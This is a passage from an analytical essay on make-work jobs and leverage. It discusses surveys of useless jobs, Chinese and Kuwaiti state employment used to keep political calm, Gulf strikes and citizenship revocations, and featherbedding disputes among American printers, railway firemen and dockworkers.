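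Graeber's claim that a large and rapidly growing number of people know their own jobs are useless is easier to test. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) used surveys of 100,000 workers in 47 countries at four points in time. About 8% considered their job socially useless and another 17% were doubtful, with no trend over time. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) tested five of Graeber's hypotheses on European Union data and found that the main ones failed. Only about one worker in twenty felt their job was useless.

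American data support the theory more strongly. In *'Bullshit' After All*, Walo (2023) found that people in the occupations Graeber had singled out were more likely than others to consider their work socially useless, with law as the only exception. But Walo also found that alienation and poor working conditions influenced the answers. Bad conditions can make a job seem pointless even when it is useful, according to the University of Zurich's account of the research.

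These surveys can't count make-work, because a job's value to society is separate from whether an employer needs it done. A telemarketer may think the job worthless while earning the firm a profit, and an extra crew member on a train may believe that the train is safer with two people. Some of the causes that Dur and van Lent consider, such as strict job protection, would produce make-work, but others, such as harmful but profitable work, would not. Walo also found that the feeling of uselessness was more common in private firms than in the public sector. This fits poorly with the view that governments create most pointless jobs to keep the peace, although Graeber blamed corporations too.

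The surveys are more useful on self-respect. Dur and van Lent found that most workers care about having a useful job and suffer when they think theirs is useless. Soffia and colleagues found that a sense of uselessness was associated with poor wellbeing. Unhappiness could also make people more critical of their jobs, so it isn't clear which causes which. Still, a government that hopes to calm people by making them feel valued should probably give them work they can see as useful.

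The refugees' answers complicate this a little. They seemed to care more about their standing in the family than about serving the community, and a wage might earn someone respect at home even if the work is known to be pointless. Hussam and colleagues didn't tell some workers that the data were useful and others that nobody would read them, so their trial can't settle this.

### Hiring where officials expect trouble

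China offers the most direct evidence that governments use jobs to prevent unrest. Wen (2022), in *State Employment as a Strategy of Autocratic Control in China*, studied the conflict between the government and separatists among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's north-west. In years and counties where the threat of unrest was higher, state-owned firms hired more men from ethnic minorities, the group most likely to take part in the conflict. These men's wages rose, and fewer of them worked for private firms. If demand from private employers had raised their wages, private firms should have employed more of them.

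In a 2023 version, Wen estimates that state firms implicitly received a 26% subsidy on the wages of minority men. This is one of the few measures of the political value of a job, the s in the wage formula given earlier. On a wage of 100, it suggests that the government was willing to cover about 26 to keep the peace, and the firm would have to get the other 74 from the worker's output. So most of these jobs were probably not make-work. The government also raised cash transfers to minority men when the threat was high, mainly to those without work, so it didn't treat jobs as the only way to calm people.

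State firms seem to respond similarly to industrial disputes. *Labor Unrest and State-owned Enterprises* reports that they added jobs after nearby labour unrest, which reduced their productivity, while other firms did not react. The response was larger where local government finances were sound. Zhu (2018), in *Social Stability and Resource Allocation within Business Groups*, found that state-owned business groups moved money to their firms in places affected by unrest, and that those firms spent some of it on higher labour payments. Zhu calls this a carrot-and-stick approach. Where a government uses both, it is hard to know how much of any later calm is due to the jobs.

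All of this shows that officials act as if jobs prevent unrest, but not that jobs actually do. *Labor Unrest and State-owned Enterprises* concludes that state firms can soften the social and economic effects of unrest. But a master's thesis, *The Role of China's State-owned Enterprises in Preserving Social Stability* (Jiang, 2020), found that protests and labour disputes increased between 2001 and 2011 in provinces where state firms' share of employment rose. Jiang takes this as a sign that state firms may not be very effective at preventing unrest. However, if state firms hire because officials expect trouble, jobs and protests would rise together even if the jobs prevented some unrest.

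The government of Tibet went further and tried to provide public jobs for all its graduates. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, the policy left the region with a bloated civil service and a long-term expense, because the state could dismiss formal employees only for serious misconduct. Officials appear to have quietly dropped the policy in mid-2016. Graduates who already had permanent posts were secure, but later graduates had only the government's promise of a job, which it could abandon.

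Peace after hiring doesn't show that the people hired have gained any power. They may be quiet because they forced the government to give them something, or because they are afraid of losing what they were given. Many of the unemployed in the 1930s were also quiet, even though they lacked the power that comes from having work to withhold.

Wen's results suggest that the threat of unrest benefited minority men as a group, since their wages rose with it. But this leverage came from the possibility that some of them would rebel, and a man who took a job and settled down did nothing to maintain it. If hiring calms people so well that officials stop worrying about unrest, officials may value the jobs less, and wages may fall. Or they might decide that the peace depends on the jobs and keep paying for them. Outsiders would struggle to tell which was happening until the government tried to cut the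 payroll and either succeeded or had to back down.

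## Public jobs paid for by oil: the Gulf states

The Gulf's oil monarchies have for decades kept a large share of their working citizens on the public payroll, although the oil that pays their salaries could be produced with far fewer of them. When oil prices fall, governments look for savings, and it becomes clearer what public employees can protect from cuts. Kuwait is the most useful case because its citizens had leverage beyond holding a public job. Until 2024 they elected a parliament that openly opposed the government, and some worked in places where a strike could halt trade.

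### From oil to salaries

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy set out the idea in a 1970 essay on Iran, whose government could use foreign payments for oil to spend heavily without first building an economy it could tax. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani extended it to the Arab oil exporters in the 1980s. Beblawi stressed that in such a state only a small part of the population produces the income, while most people only share in it. Luciani argued that rulers who don't need to collect taxes have less reason to offer people a say in return.

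The theory is mainly about taxes, but it also applies to work. A government funded by taxes loses revenue when people stop working, while a rentier government loses only what they produced for it, which may be very little.

In Kuwait, the state oil company sells the crude and its profits go to the government. Oil and the returns on the state's investments supplied about 91% of government revenue in 2025, based on figures in the International Monetary Fund's regular review of the economy, *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). About 80% of the state budget goes to salaries and subsidies, according to Sergie's *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* (2026). The public wage bill alone was more than 31% of GDP in the 2024/25 fiscal year, the highest share in the Gulf and one of the highest in the world.

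In mid-2026, 80.1% of Kuwaiti workers (397,165 people) held public jobs, while foreigners made up 96.4% of the private workforce. These official figures appear in *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026) from GPA, a trade body for payroll managers. Another 883,308 foreigners worked in private homes. Michael Herb, a political scientist who studies the Gulf monarchies, points out in *Nation of Bureaucrats* (2009) that Kuwait's private firms pay little tax and employ few citizens. Most Kuwaitis therefore have little immediate stake in whether those firms do well.

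The political scientist Steffen Hertog argues that the division arises because citizens and private employers have little reason to seek each other out. Citizens can hold out for a government post with good pay and short hours, while private employers can hire migrants who accept much lower wages and whose right to stay in the country has usually depended on their employer. Hertog has suggested paying citizens part of the oil income in cash, so that they wouldn't need a government post to get a share of it.

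### How much of the payroll is make-work

Many of these jobs are useful, since Kuwait needs teachers, doctors and soldiers, but the official statistics don't separate them from make-work. According to Arab Times' *Kuwait Private Sector Employs 96% Expatriates* (2026), 385,100 Kuwaitis worked in "public administration, defense and compulsory social security" at the end of 2025, and only 1,357 in education. The larger category must include most of the country's state teachers, so it doesn't show how many public employees are idle.

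Even so, the payroll is probably much larger than the work requires. The IMF notes that Kuwait does worse than its Gulf neighbours on measures of government effectiveness and education, despite spending more on staff, and that promotion depends more on length of service than on performance. The government also employs about 130,400 foreigners, a quarter of its workforce. If it needs them despite having so many citizens on the payroll, they are probably doing some of the necessary work.

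The gap between public and private pay gives a rough idea of how much of the spending is political. The IMF estimates that a public job pays 40% to 60% more than a comparable private one. If the private job pays 100, the public one pays 140 to 160, so 29% to 38% of the public salary exceeds what the government would need to pay for the same person's services. This is close to the 26% that Wen estimated for minority men in Chinese state firms. The true share could be higher, because private firms have to pay Kuwaitis extra to compete with the government. It could also be lower, because public pay scales include about 60 kinds of allowance, and the government may keep some of these out of habit.

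The premium makes the job more valuable to its holder, and therefore more painful to lose. Someone who moved from a public job paying 150 to a private one paying 100 would lose a third of their income, along with shorter hours and better job security. In the wage formula, the outside option is well below the wage, so a public employee has a strong reason not to offend the employer.

### What citizens won in 2011 and 2012

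After uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt brought down two long-standing rulers in early 2011, Gulf governments responded with public spending. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia pledged about $93 billion for more government jobs and services, according to Fox News' *Kuwait warns strikers says oil shipping normal* (2011). In Oman, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs as protests in the port city of Sohar turned deadly. Qatar later raised pay and benefits by 60% for public employees and by up to 120% for some military officers.

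The Saudi and Omani packages were meant to hire people who had no jobs and so could not strike. Whatever leverage they had came from the possibility of unrest. Qatar's raises went to people who already had posts, but Qatar had no comparable protests, so fear of events elsewhere and a large oil income were apparently enough to prompt the raises.

In January, Kuwait's emir ordered a grant of $3,559 and free food for every citizen. Strikes then began, and in September state oil workers received raises of 15.5% to 66% after threatening to walk out. Dozens of other groups tried to do the same. The law allowed strikes only in the private sector, where hardly any Kuwaitis worked.

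| Who acted | What they stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Oil workers, September 2011 | Nothing, since the threat was enough | Raises of 15.5% to 66% |
| Customs officers, October 2011 | Ships entering and leaving port | A promise to meet their demands after two days |
| Airline staff, October 2011 | Flights, for about eight hours | A minister's agreement to a 30% raise |
| Labour ministry inspectors, October 2011 | Some council meetings | The ministry gave their tasks to other staff |
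| Oil workers, April 2016 | More than half of oil output at the lowest point | A 7.5% raise a month later |

The table suggests that a group's position mattered a great deal. Some groups had hold-up power, the ability to stop production that others depend on and cannot quickly replace. TradeArabia's *Kuwait customs workers end strike* (2011) reported that about 3,000 customs officers delayed at least five oil tankers. The government threatened to replace them with soldiers but had to offer them something within two days. The labour ministry's inspectors could only postpone meetings. The International Trade Union Confederation's *2012 Annual Survey of Violations of Trade Union Rights* (2012) reported their complaint that less qualified people were doing their work, which also meant that the ministry could manage without them for a while.

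Even before its Kuwaiti staff went on strike, critics thought Kuwait Airways had far too many employees. It had 5,000 staff, about 2,000 of them Kuwaiti, for 17 aircraft, and had lost money for several years. The National's *Flights disrupted during brief strike; Kuwait then boosts pay* reports that the Kuwaiti staff stopped work at 8 a.m. and ended the strike at about 4 p.m., after the communications minister agreed to their demands. The airline combined flights and leased an aircraft from a competitor, but hundreds of passengers were stranded.

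The strikers won even though, if the critics were right, many of them held make-work jobs. Surplus staff have little leverage on their own, but when everyone walks out together, they share the leverage of the colleagues whom the airline needs to fly. This would not help clerks in a ministry where nobody has much to do, because they have no essential colleagues. Shared leverage also gives an employer a reason to keep surplus staff away from essential ones.

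The raise that a minister had promised airline staff under pressure still needed approval from the Civil Service Commission, and both the airline staff and the customs officers walked out again in March 2012. By then the government had announced a 25% rise in basic pay for all its employees, which several unions thought too small, according to Business Recorder's *Kuwait Airways cuts more flights on 2nd day of strike*. A senior legal official suggested dismissing all the customs and airline strikers.

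The general raise is harder to explain by hold-up power because it included a 12.5% increase for pensioners, who had no work to withhold. Reuters' *Kuwait hikes state wages, to act vs inflation* (2012) linked the decision to the previous year's strikes and to a February election in which an Islamist-led opposition won control of parliament. The strikers may have forced the government to act, but the pensioners' increase looks more like a response to voters.

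The government could also easily afford the raise. Arab News' *Kuwait wages up 25% in inflation battle* (2012) reported a budget surplus of $47 billion in the first nine months of 2011, nearly twice the previous year's. Prices had risen 4.8% during 2011, so part of the raise only made up for inflation. The finance minister nevertheless warned that public wages had reached about 85% of oil revenue, and the central bank governor resigned in protest at the growth in spending.

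### Unrest by people who were not citizens

Fear of unrest alone does not explain these gains, because other groups in Kuwait did not share in them. The Bidun are stateless Arabs, many of whose families have lived in the country for generations. In February 2011 some of them demonstrated for citizenship, jobs and the free services that Kuwaitis receive. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets, at least 30 people were injured, and officials threatened to deport Bidun who protested, along with their families.

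Migrants did most of the work that kept the economy going, but that didn't protect them. In February 2013, according to the union confederation ITUC, about 100 cleaners in state care homes went on strike to have their pay raised from 60 to 100 dinars a month. Managers called the police, who ended the strike with threats, and Bangladeshi embassy staff warned the workers that they could be deported. At Kuwait Airways, foreign employees had been advised to keep working during their Kuwaiti colleagues' strike because the company could sack them without notice.

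So the people doing needed work often had less leverage than the people holding surplus jobs. People would have noticed a cleaner's absence sooner than a clerk's, but the government could deport the cleaner and hire another. It couldn't easily deport a Kuwaiti clerk, who could also vote and complain in public. The clerk's political value came from being a citizen, and the government paid for it through the job.

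### The oil strike of 2016

By 2016 oil prices had fallen, and Kuwait's government wanted to put public employees on uniform pay scales under a plan called the Strategic Alternative. Oil workers expected it to cut their pay and benefits. On 17 April, between 7,000 and 13,000 of the roughly 18,000 Kuwaitis in the industry went on strike, according to union members' estimates in The Express Tribune's *Kuwait freedoms make austerity drive tricky for government* (2016). Output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to as little as 1.1 million. At $40 a barrel, roughly the price at the time, the missing 1.9 million barrels would have been worth $76 million a day, though oil left in the ground can be sold later.

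The state company had prepared for the strike. It had the National Guard on hand to protect the plants and keep them running, and one of its subsidiaries asked Egypt and India for technicians. The strike ended after three days. The union said it had stopped out of respect for the emir, and ministers denied making any concessions. A month later the government agreed to a 7.5% raise. Al Bawaba's *Kuwait caves in to striking oil workers' salary demands* (2016) called the raise a blow to the plan to bring up to 20,000 oil workers into the new pay system.

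Most of these workers were not in make-work jobs, so their strike is a useful benchmark for what needed workers could win. They gained much less than oil workers had in 2011 without stopping work, probably because of the state of the budget. In 2011 the government had a large surplus and there were uprisings nearby, while in 2016 it was projecting a deficit of 12.2 billion dinars after its contributions to the sovereign wealth fund. Even workers with strong hold-up power can win only what their employer is able and willing to pay.

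### Whether parliament made the difference

Herb's comparison of Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates is the best guide to parliament's effect. Citizens of both countries live largely on oil income, and few of them work for private firms. But Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf, and *Nation of Bureaucrats* argues that it reflected the interests of citizens employed by the state, so strongly that many people saw it as an obstacle to private business. Emirati citizens had little political voice, and policy there followed the interests of capitalists, especially the ruling families, who stood to gain from new industries.

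Herb's *The Wages of Oil* examines why Kuwait was ahead of the other Gulf monarchies in political freedom but behind them in moving its economy away from oil. If Herb is right, both differences have the same cause. Public employees who can vote will use their votes to protect the payroll, and they have little reason to support a private sector that would mainly employ foreigners. The comparison also implies that public jobs don't by themselves give people a political voice, since Emiratis had such jobs but no parliament in which to defend them.

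Kuwait's parliament may have done more to protect citizens' gains than to win them. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also raised spending in the boom of 2011, without a powerful parliament or free unions. But by May 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the other five Gulf monarchies had all begun to cut subsidies or hold back public pay, while Kuwait's parliament was still discussing reforms and the government had set no timetable. Another possible explanation for the delay is Kuwait's large savings, which made it affordable.

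Governments without elections can also back down, as Saudi Arabia did. In September 2016 it cut the allowances of public employees, who had no legal union or elected parliament to turn to. It restored them seven months later. Officials said the budget had improved, but there had also been online complaints and calls for protest. This fits the view that a ruler's concern about unrest can protect public employees' pay for a while, though the employees had no way to make the restoration permanent.

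### What the jobs did not protect

Kuwait's emir, Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, took power in December 2023 and dissolved the National Assembly in February 2024. Voters elected a new assembly in April, and he dissolved it in May. He also suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, according to The New Arab's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of former MP Mohammad Al-Mahan and relatives*.

Meanwhile, Kuwait's government began to strip people of their citizenship. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that monitors decrees in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or 4.6% of all citizens, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. The article also quotes an anonymous Kuwaiti academic's estimate that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000 with dependants, or between one in six and one in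 five Kuwaitis. The interior minister gave a much lower number, close to 50,000, in August 2025.

Some of these people lost their public jobs, and others kept them on worse terms. Government agencies dismissed employees who had lost their citizenship under a 2024 decree and removed them from staff records, as Al Amir reported in *Kuwait terminates employment of individuals whose citizenship has been revoked*. In October 2025 the Civil Service Bureau sent ministries the names of people accused of obtaining citizenship by fraud. Arab Times' *Officials Stripped of Kuwaiti Nationality Barred from Continuing in Government Jobs* (2025) reports that the people named were not to continue in their posts until the authorities had settled the legal and financial consequences.

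Women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage fared better. They were the largest group to lose citizenship, with an estimated 31,703 losing it between December 2024 and February 2025 alone. The government let those in public jobs keep their full salaries, but on annual contracts it could decline to renew, according to Arab Times' *3,701 individuals stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship* (2024). It also reserved supervisory posts for citizens, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait approves full employment entitlements for female government workers stripped of citizenship*. In October 2026, the state oil company similarly moved former citizens to special contracts, according to Arab Times' *KPC changes employment terms for ex-Kuwaitis* (2026).

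An annual contract lets the government dismiss someone at each renewal without finding fault with their work. The interior minister said women in this group would get their privileges back only if their "security file is clean". This makes a secure public job more like the job given by a patron, discussed earlier, which the holder keeps by staying out of trouble.

Officials describe the campaign as a correction of the records. They say that many people forged documents, gave false information or held a second nationality, which Kuwaiti law forbids. The interior minister has also said that a new law was needed to prevent abuse of the welfare benefits that come with citizenship. New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had acquired their nationality legally, as wives of Kuwaitis, through service to the country or as the children of Kuwaiti mothers. Rights groups say that the government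 has targeted its opponents. GCHR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* reports that one critic, Al-Hussainan, went to the Kuwaiti embassy in London with an appeal to the emir on 28 July 2026 and learned that evening of a decision to revoke her own citizenship.

The government may also have wanted to save money, since Middle East Eye describes economic considerations as a major factor and each citizen has a claim on state spending. But it kept paying the women in public jobs, so it can't have saved much on that part of the payroll.

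Whatever its motive, the campaign shows how a ruler can shrink a group that depends on the state. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, farmers recruited newcomers to stay powerful. A member of Kuwait's ruling family did something similar in the 1960s and 1970s. He wanted to become crown prince and had large numbers of Bedouin registered as full citizens, expecting them to vote for loyal candidates. New Lines Magazine cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that Bedouin rose from 21% of voters in 1963 to 45% in 1975. Their descendants later became the core of the opposition. In August 2026, the government reduced the electorate by barring all naturalised citizens from voting, as Semafor reported in *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026).

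Kuwait's courts can now do little to stop the government from revoking citizenship. *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns*, by the human rights group ADHRB, describes an April 2026 law that treats decisions on nationality as sovereign acts and sharply limits judges' power to review them.

Almost 400,000 Kuwaitis were on the public payroll at the time, including the oil workers and customs officers who had stopped trade before. New Lines Magazine found little public criticism of the revocations. A former member of parliament told the magazine that the authorities immediately silence anyone who speaks, while others attributed the lack of criticism to disappointment with the old opposition. Fear of losing a well-paid post may also have kept some people quiet, but it is hard to separate from fear of arrest or of losing citizenship. Public employees'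 ability to win raises did not enable them to defend the parliament or their fellow citizens' nationality.

### Moving citizens off the payroll

The IMF recommends that Kuwait shrink its public payroll slowly by raising pay more slowly than prices and recruiting no more people than retire. If hiring continues at its current pace, the wage bill could reach 45% of GDP by 2050. The IMF's reform plan would save 2.5% of GDP a year by 2030.

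Workers find it hard to resist slow pay cuts. Suppose a public job pays 150, a comparable private job pays 100, prices and private pay rise by 2% a year, and public pay rises by 1%. After ten years, the public job would pay 136 in today's money, and its premium over the private job would have fallen from 50% to 36%. Because cash pay would never have fallen, workers would have had no obvious moment to strike.

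A hiring cap mostly affects people who don't yet have jobs and so cannot strike. The World Bank's *Kuwait* cites an estimate that youth unemployment was 15.1% in 2025, almost seven times the overall rate. Young Kuwaitis could once have complained to parliament about this, but no parliament was sitting in January 2026, when the Civil Service Council approved changes that tie allowances to performance.

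Some citizens already seem to be moving into private jobs. The IMF reports that in 2024, for the first time in at least ten years, private firms provided more of Kuwaitis' new jobs than the government did. This was partly because the government was hiring little and many of its employees were retiring. Herb notes in *Diversification strategies for the Gulf monarchies* that a Gulf economy can diversify with or without its citizens' labour, and that employers prefer foreigners. A government that wants its citizens in private jobs therefore has to cover the extra cost of employing them or make employers pay it.

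Saudi Arabia chose mainly to make private employers pay for its citizens' jobs. Since 2011 its Nitaqat programme has graded private firms by the share of Saudis on their staff and restricted visas for foreign workers at firms that fall short. Jennifer Peck's *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (2017) estimates that the programme added 63,000 Saudi jobs in its first 16 months but caused about 11,000 firms to close. The number of Saudis in private jobs passed two million in 2022, according to the labour ministry.

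Private jobs can also be make-work. To meet the quota, some firms have put Saudis on the payroll and given them little or nothing to do, at the firms' own expense. These workers may still be better placed than a Kuwaiti clerk, who has only one government to work for. Many firms need Saudi employees to get visas for foreign workers, so a Saudi who is unhappy at one firm can try another. But this advantage depends on the quota, which the government could abolish.

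The war that began in February 2026 was a harsher test of whether a rentier state can keep paying. The World Bank reported in April that disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had halted Kuwait's oil exports. Assuming three months of disruption, it expected the economy to shrink by 6.4% in 2026, government revenue to fall from 45.6% to 39.7% of GDP and the budget deficit to grow from 2.5% to 6.6%. Kuwait is an extreme case, because Saudi Arabia and the Emirates can send some of their oil by pipeline to ports outside the strait.

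The shock did not shrink the public payroll, at least at first. The World Bank still expected government consumption, which includes public salaries, to grow by 0.3% in 2026. The number of Kuwaitis in public jobs rose by about 2,000 in the first half of the year. Before the war, the IMF estimated the assets of Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund at 640% of GDP, enough to cover about 20 years of the public wage bill, though the law reserves most of the money for future generations.

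The government briefly became more cautious in how it treated its citizens. It stopped its weekly announcements of citizenship revocations when the war began, and New Lines Magazine reports that it softened its rhetoric while Iranian missiles were falling. Within days of the April ceasefire, it revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people.

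## Jobs kept by the threat of stopping production: featherbedding

Kuwait Airways' surplus staff won a raise because they walked out with colleagues whom the airline needed. Unions in private industry have used similar leverage to keep surplus jobs through featherbedding, which means rules or contracts that make an employer keep or pay more workers than the work needs. A private employer gains no votes or public calm from featherbedding, and usually agrees to it because the union, like Kuwait's customs officers, has hold-up power.

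Workers have the most hold-up power when a stoppage is expensive from the first day and nobody else can do their work. A newspaper publisher that misses a morning can't sell that day's papers later, and a ship costs its owner money while it waits in port. Suppose a strike would last ten days and cost an employer 10,000 a day. Two unneeded workers paid 150 a day each would cost 300 a day in total, so the employer could keep them for 333 working days before they cost more than the strike.

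### Why an employer might agree to extra jobs

In the usual textbook model, a union and an employer agree on a wage, and the employer then decides how many people to hire. McDonald and Solow (1981), in *Wage Bargaining and Employment*, showed that both sides can do better by bargaining over the wage and the number of jobs together. Economists call this efficient bargaining because no other deal would help one side without hurting the other.

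Suppose the first worker adds 200 a day to the value of output, the second 180, the third 160, the fourth 140 and the fifth 120. Each could earn 100 elsewhere. At a wage of 150, the employer hires only the first three, because the others would add less than their wage.

| What they bargain over | Workers | Wage | Output | Employer's profit | Workers' total gain over their outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
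| Pay only | 3 | 150 | 540 | 90 | 150 |
| Pay and numbers | 5 | 140 | 800 | 100 | 200 |

Both sides prefer the second deal, but the employer has a reason to break it. The fifth worker costs 140 and brings in 120, so dismissing that worker would raise profit from 100 to 120. Johnson (1986), in *Work Rules, Featherbedding, and Pareto-Optimal Union-Management Bargaining*, notes that unions almost never negotiate total employment, partly because employers know more about demand and could easily cheat. Unions more often negotiate how many people must work on each machine, which anyone can check by counting. In 1976, 21% of workers under large American union contracts had a rule on crew size, excluding railways and airlines, where such rules were very common.

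A crew-size rule is only a partial substitute for a promise about total jobs, because the employer can still cut jobs by running fewer machines. *Efficient Bargains and the McDonald-Solow Conjecture* (Clark, 1990) confirms that bargaining over crew size and bargaining over total jobs don't generally lead to the same result.

Efficient bargaining explains why a firm might employ more people than it would choose to at the agreed wage, but it doesn't explain useless jobs. The fifth worker in the example is overpaid but not idle, producing 120, which is more than the 100 available elsewhere.

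Useless jobs are harder to explain because they waste what the workers could have earned in other jobs. Suppose a firm needs exactly ten workers and pays them 150 each, when they could earn 100 elsewhere. It would willingly hire two more with nothing to do only if its wage bill stayed at 1,500, so the wage would have to fall to 125. The workers' total gain over what they could earn elsewhere would then fall from 500 to 300, because the two extra workers would give up 200 in outside earnings.

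A union would accept this only if it cared much more about the number of jobs than about pay. Johnson adds that the workers must account for a small part of the firm's costs, they must earn far more than they could elsewhere, and the firm must have no productive use for the extra people. Johnson thought railway firemen and newspaper typographers met these conditions, since new technology had reduced the need for both.

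A union's power to stop production can explain why an employer makes a concession, but the union's priorities determine whether it takes that concession as jobs or as money. Bridgman (2015) describes models in which unions that care about employment use wasteful work rules to get a share of a firm's surplus.

### What American law forbids

American newspaper printers had one of the purest forms of make-work. After the linotype machine arrived in 1890, newspapers could print an advertisement from a mould supplied by another publisher, without setting the type again. The printers' union got publishers to agree that each newspaper's own printers would set the advertisement anyway, at regular pay. Printers called this "setting bogus". They corrected the type and then usually melted it down unused.

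The practice took up 2% to 5% of printers' time, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953). It cost The New York Times about $150,000 a year and a Rochester newspaper just over $5,000. Printers fitted it into slack periods, so it rarely delayed real work. Some publishers benefited, because it imposed costs on competitors who would otherwise have used the moulds for almost nothing.

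Congress had tried to limit featherbedding in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947. Section 8(b)(6) prohibits a union from making an employer pay, "in the nature of an exaction", for services that nobody performs or is going to perform. The House of Representatives had passed a much broader ban on any demand for more workers than the employer reasonably required. Senator Robert Taft said that the Senate's negotiators disliked featherbedding but thought it impractical for a board or court to decide, across hundreds of industries, how many workers were too many.

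The Supreme Court read section 8(b)(6) narrowly and ruled for the printers, with three justices dissenting. The printers had done the work, and the majority held that unions and employers could decide whether to pay for "made work". Under this reading, a union breaks the law if it demands wages for four musicians who stay at home, but not if it gets an employer to pay people to set type and throw it away. Justice Tom Clark objected that the law would be weakest against the most wasteful practices.

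The ruling left most featherbedding to bargaining, so an employer who wanted to end it had to outlast the union, pay for the jobs to be given up or persuade Congress to act. Railways were under a separate labour law but faced the same choice.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Firemen on steam locomotives fed the boiler fire, which diesels don't have. The first diesels on American main lines, in the early 1930s, ran with only an engineer in the cab. In 1935 the firemen's union threatened to strike on the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad and won a fireman's post on its diesel passenger trains, according to Horowitz, in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. A national agreement in 1937 required a fireman on nearly all diesels.

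The union could win this because steam locomotives still pulled most trains and could not run without firemen. It used that leverage to create jobs the railways did not need. The concession was cheap at first, adding about 700 jobs and $445,000 a year in costs. But as diesels replaced steam, the rule spread to almost the whole industry. By 1958, the railways were paying just over $200 million a year to about 32,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels.

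In 1957 a Canadian royal commission rejected the union's argument that these firemen kept trains safe. Engineers could see most signals themselves, another crew member already rode on the fireman's side of a freight cab, and firemen had no tools for repairs. If an engineer collapsed, an automatic control or the other crew member could stop the train.

In May 1958 the firemen's union went on strike against the Canadian Pacific Railway to keep firemen's posts. Other railway unions refused to support it, the trains ran without firemen, and the union gave in after three days. Firemen's leverage had come from their work on steam locomotives. They lost it as steam disappeared, and holding tens of thousands of surplus posts in North America could not restore it.

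American railways moved to eliminate firemen's jobs in 1959, along with other work rules that they claimed cost $500 million a year. They also wanted smaller train crews, which brought the other operating unions into the dispute. A presidential commission recommended gradually removing more than 40,000 firemen, as Time's *Railroads* reported. The unions rejected the recommendation, and by the summer of 1963 the country faced a national rail strike.

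This threat was too strong to be useful, because Congress would not let the railways stop. *Public Law 88-108* (1963) prohibited a strike over these issues and sent them to binding arbitration, which Time called the first that Congress had ever imposed in peacetime. The arbitrators filed their award on 26 November, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964).

The award let the railways eliminate 90% of the firemen's posts but protected firemen with longer service. Those with more than ten years' active service could stay until they retired or resigned. Those with at least two years could stay until the railway offered them a comparable job. Newer firemen received severance pay of up to six months' wages. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would be dismissed.

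By the time of a 1967 appeal, the railways had removed 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in separation benefits, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co* (1968). That was less than a fifth of what firemen had cost the railways in 1958 alone. When the award expired in 1966, the union argued that the old rules took effect again. The court disagreed, but held that the railways had to bargain about future rules. The union could ask for the jobs again, but it no longer had the advantage that steam locomotives had given it in the 1930s.

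### Dockworkers who sold their work rules

Dockworkers on the American west coast gave up many of their surplus jobs while they could still close the ports. Their union, the ILWU, had won rules that limited the weight of each load, set the size of work gangs and made workers handle some cargo more than once. By the late 1950s trucks and trains were taking coastal cargo away from ships, and the union's leaders expected change whether they agreed to it or not. According to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979), they also feared that the government might impose worse terms. They decided to let the employers "buy out the property rights" that workers had in the rules.

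The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers stop hiring "unnecessary men" and use four workers in a ship's hold where they had customarily used eight. In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in total. The fund paid retirement and other benefits to registered dockworkers. It also guaranteed them a certain amount of weekly pay if the new methods reduced their hours, but not if a decline in trade did.

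The agreement also made strikes more expensive for the union. If workers stopped work in violation of its terms, employers could reduce the contributions they made in exchange for the end of the old rules by up to $13,650 a day, roughly the whole daily payment.

Employers did very well from the deal. Between 1960 and 1977, the weighted tonnage of cargo nearly tripled while hours of dock work fell by about half. Keesling estimates that employers saved about $4.1 billion in labour costs, compared with $63.5 million set aside for the funds under the 1960 and 1966 agreements. The estimate assumes that without the changes each ton would have kept taking as many hours as in 1960. This overstates the savings from the agreements, since shipping containers would probably have reduced the hours anyway.

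The remaining dockworkers did well too. The cost of an hour of dock labour, including benefits, rose from $4.13 to $15.53 over the same period, while consumer prices only about doubled. But the 1966 agreement dropped the workers' pay guarantee, and they got a new one only after striking for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, with a break under a court order. The new guarantee was for 36 hours' pay a week, financed partly by a levy on containers.

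West coast employers have had the right to automate their terminals since 2008. In exchange, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, the union received better pay and pensions, the work of maintaining automated equipment, and minimum staffing levels at automated terminals. The longest-serving members will be able to retire on $113,000 a year by 2028.

On the East and Gulf coasts, a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, has resisted automation more firmly. Its strike closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. In February 2025 its members ratified a contract that raises pay by 62% over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can bring in semi-automated cranes only if they add workers. Some of these workers may be needed for safety, while others may be there because the union could close the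 port again. Unions in other industries have asked for laws requiring a human driver or crew, which would protect jobs even where a strike would achieve little.

### Leverage lost in Fleet Street and Detroit

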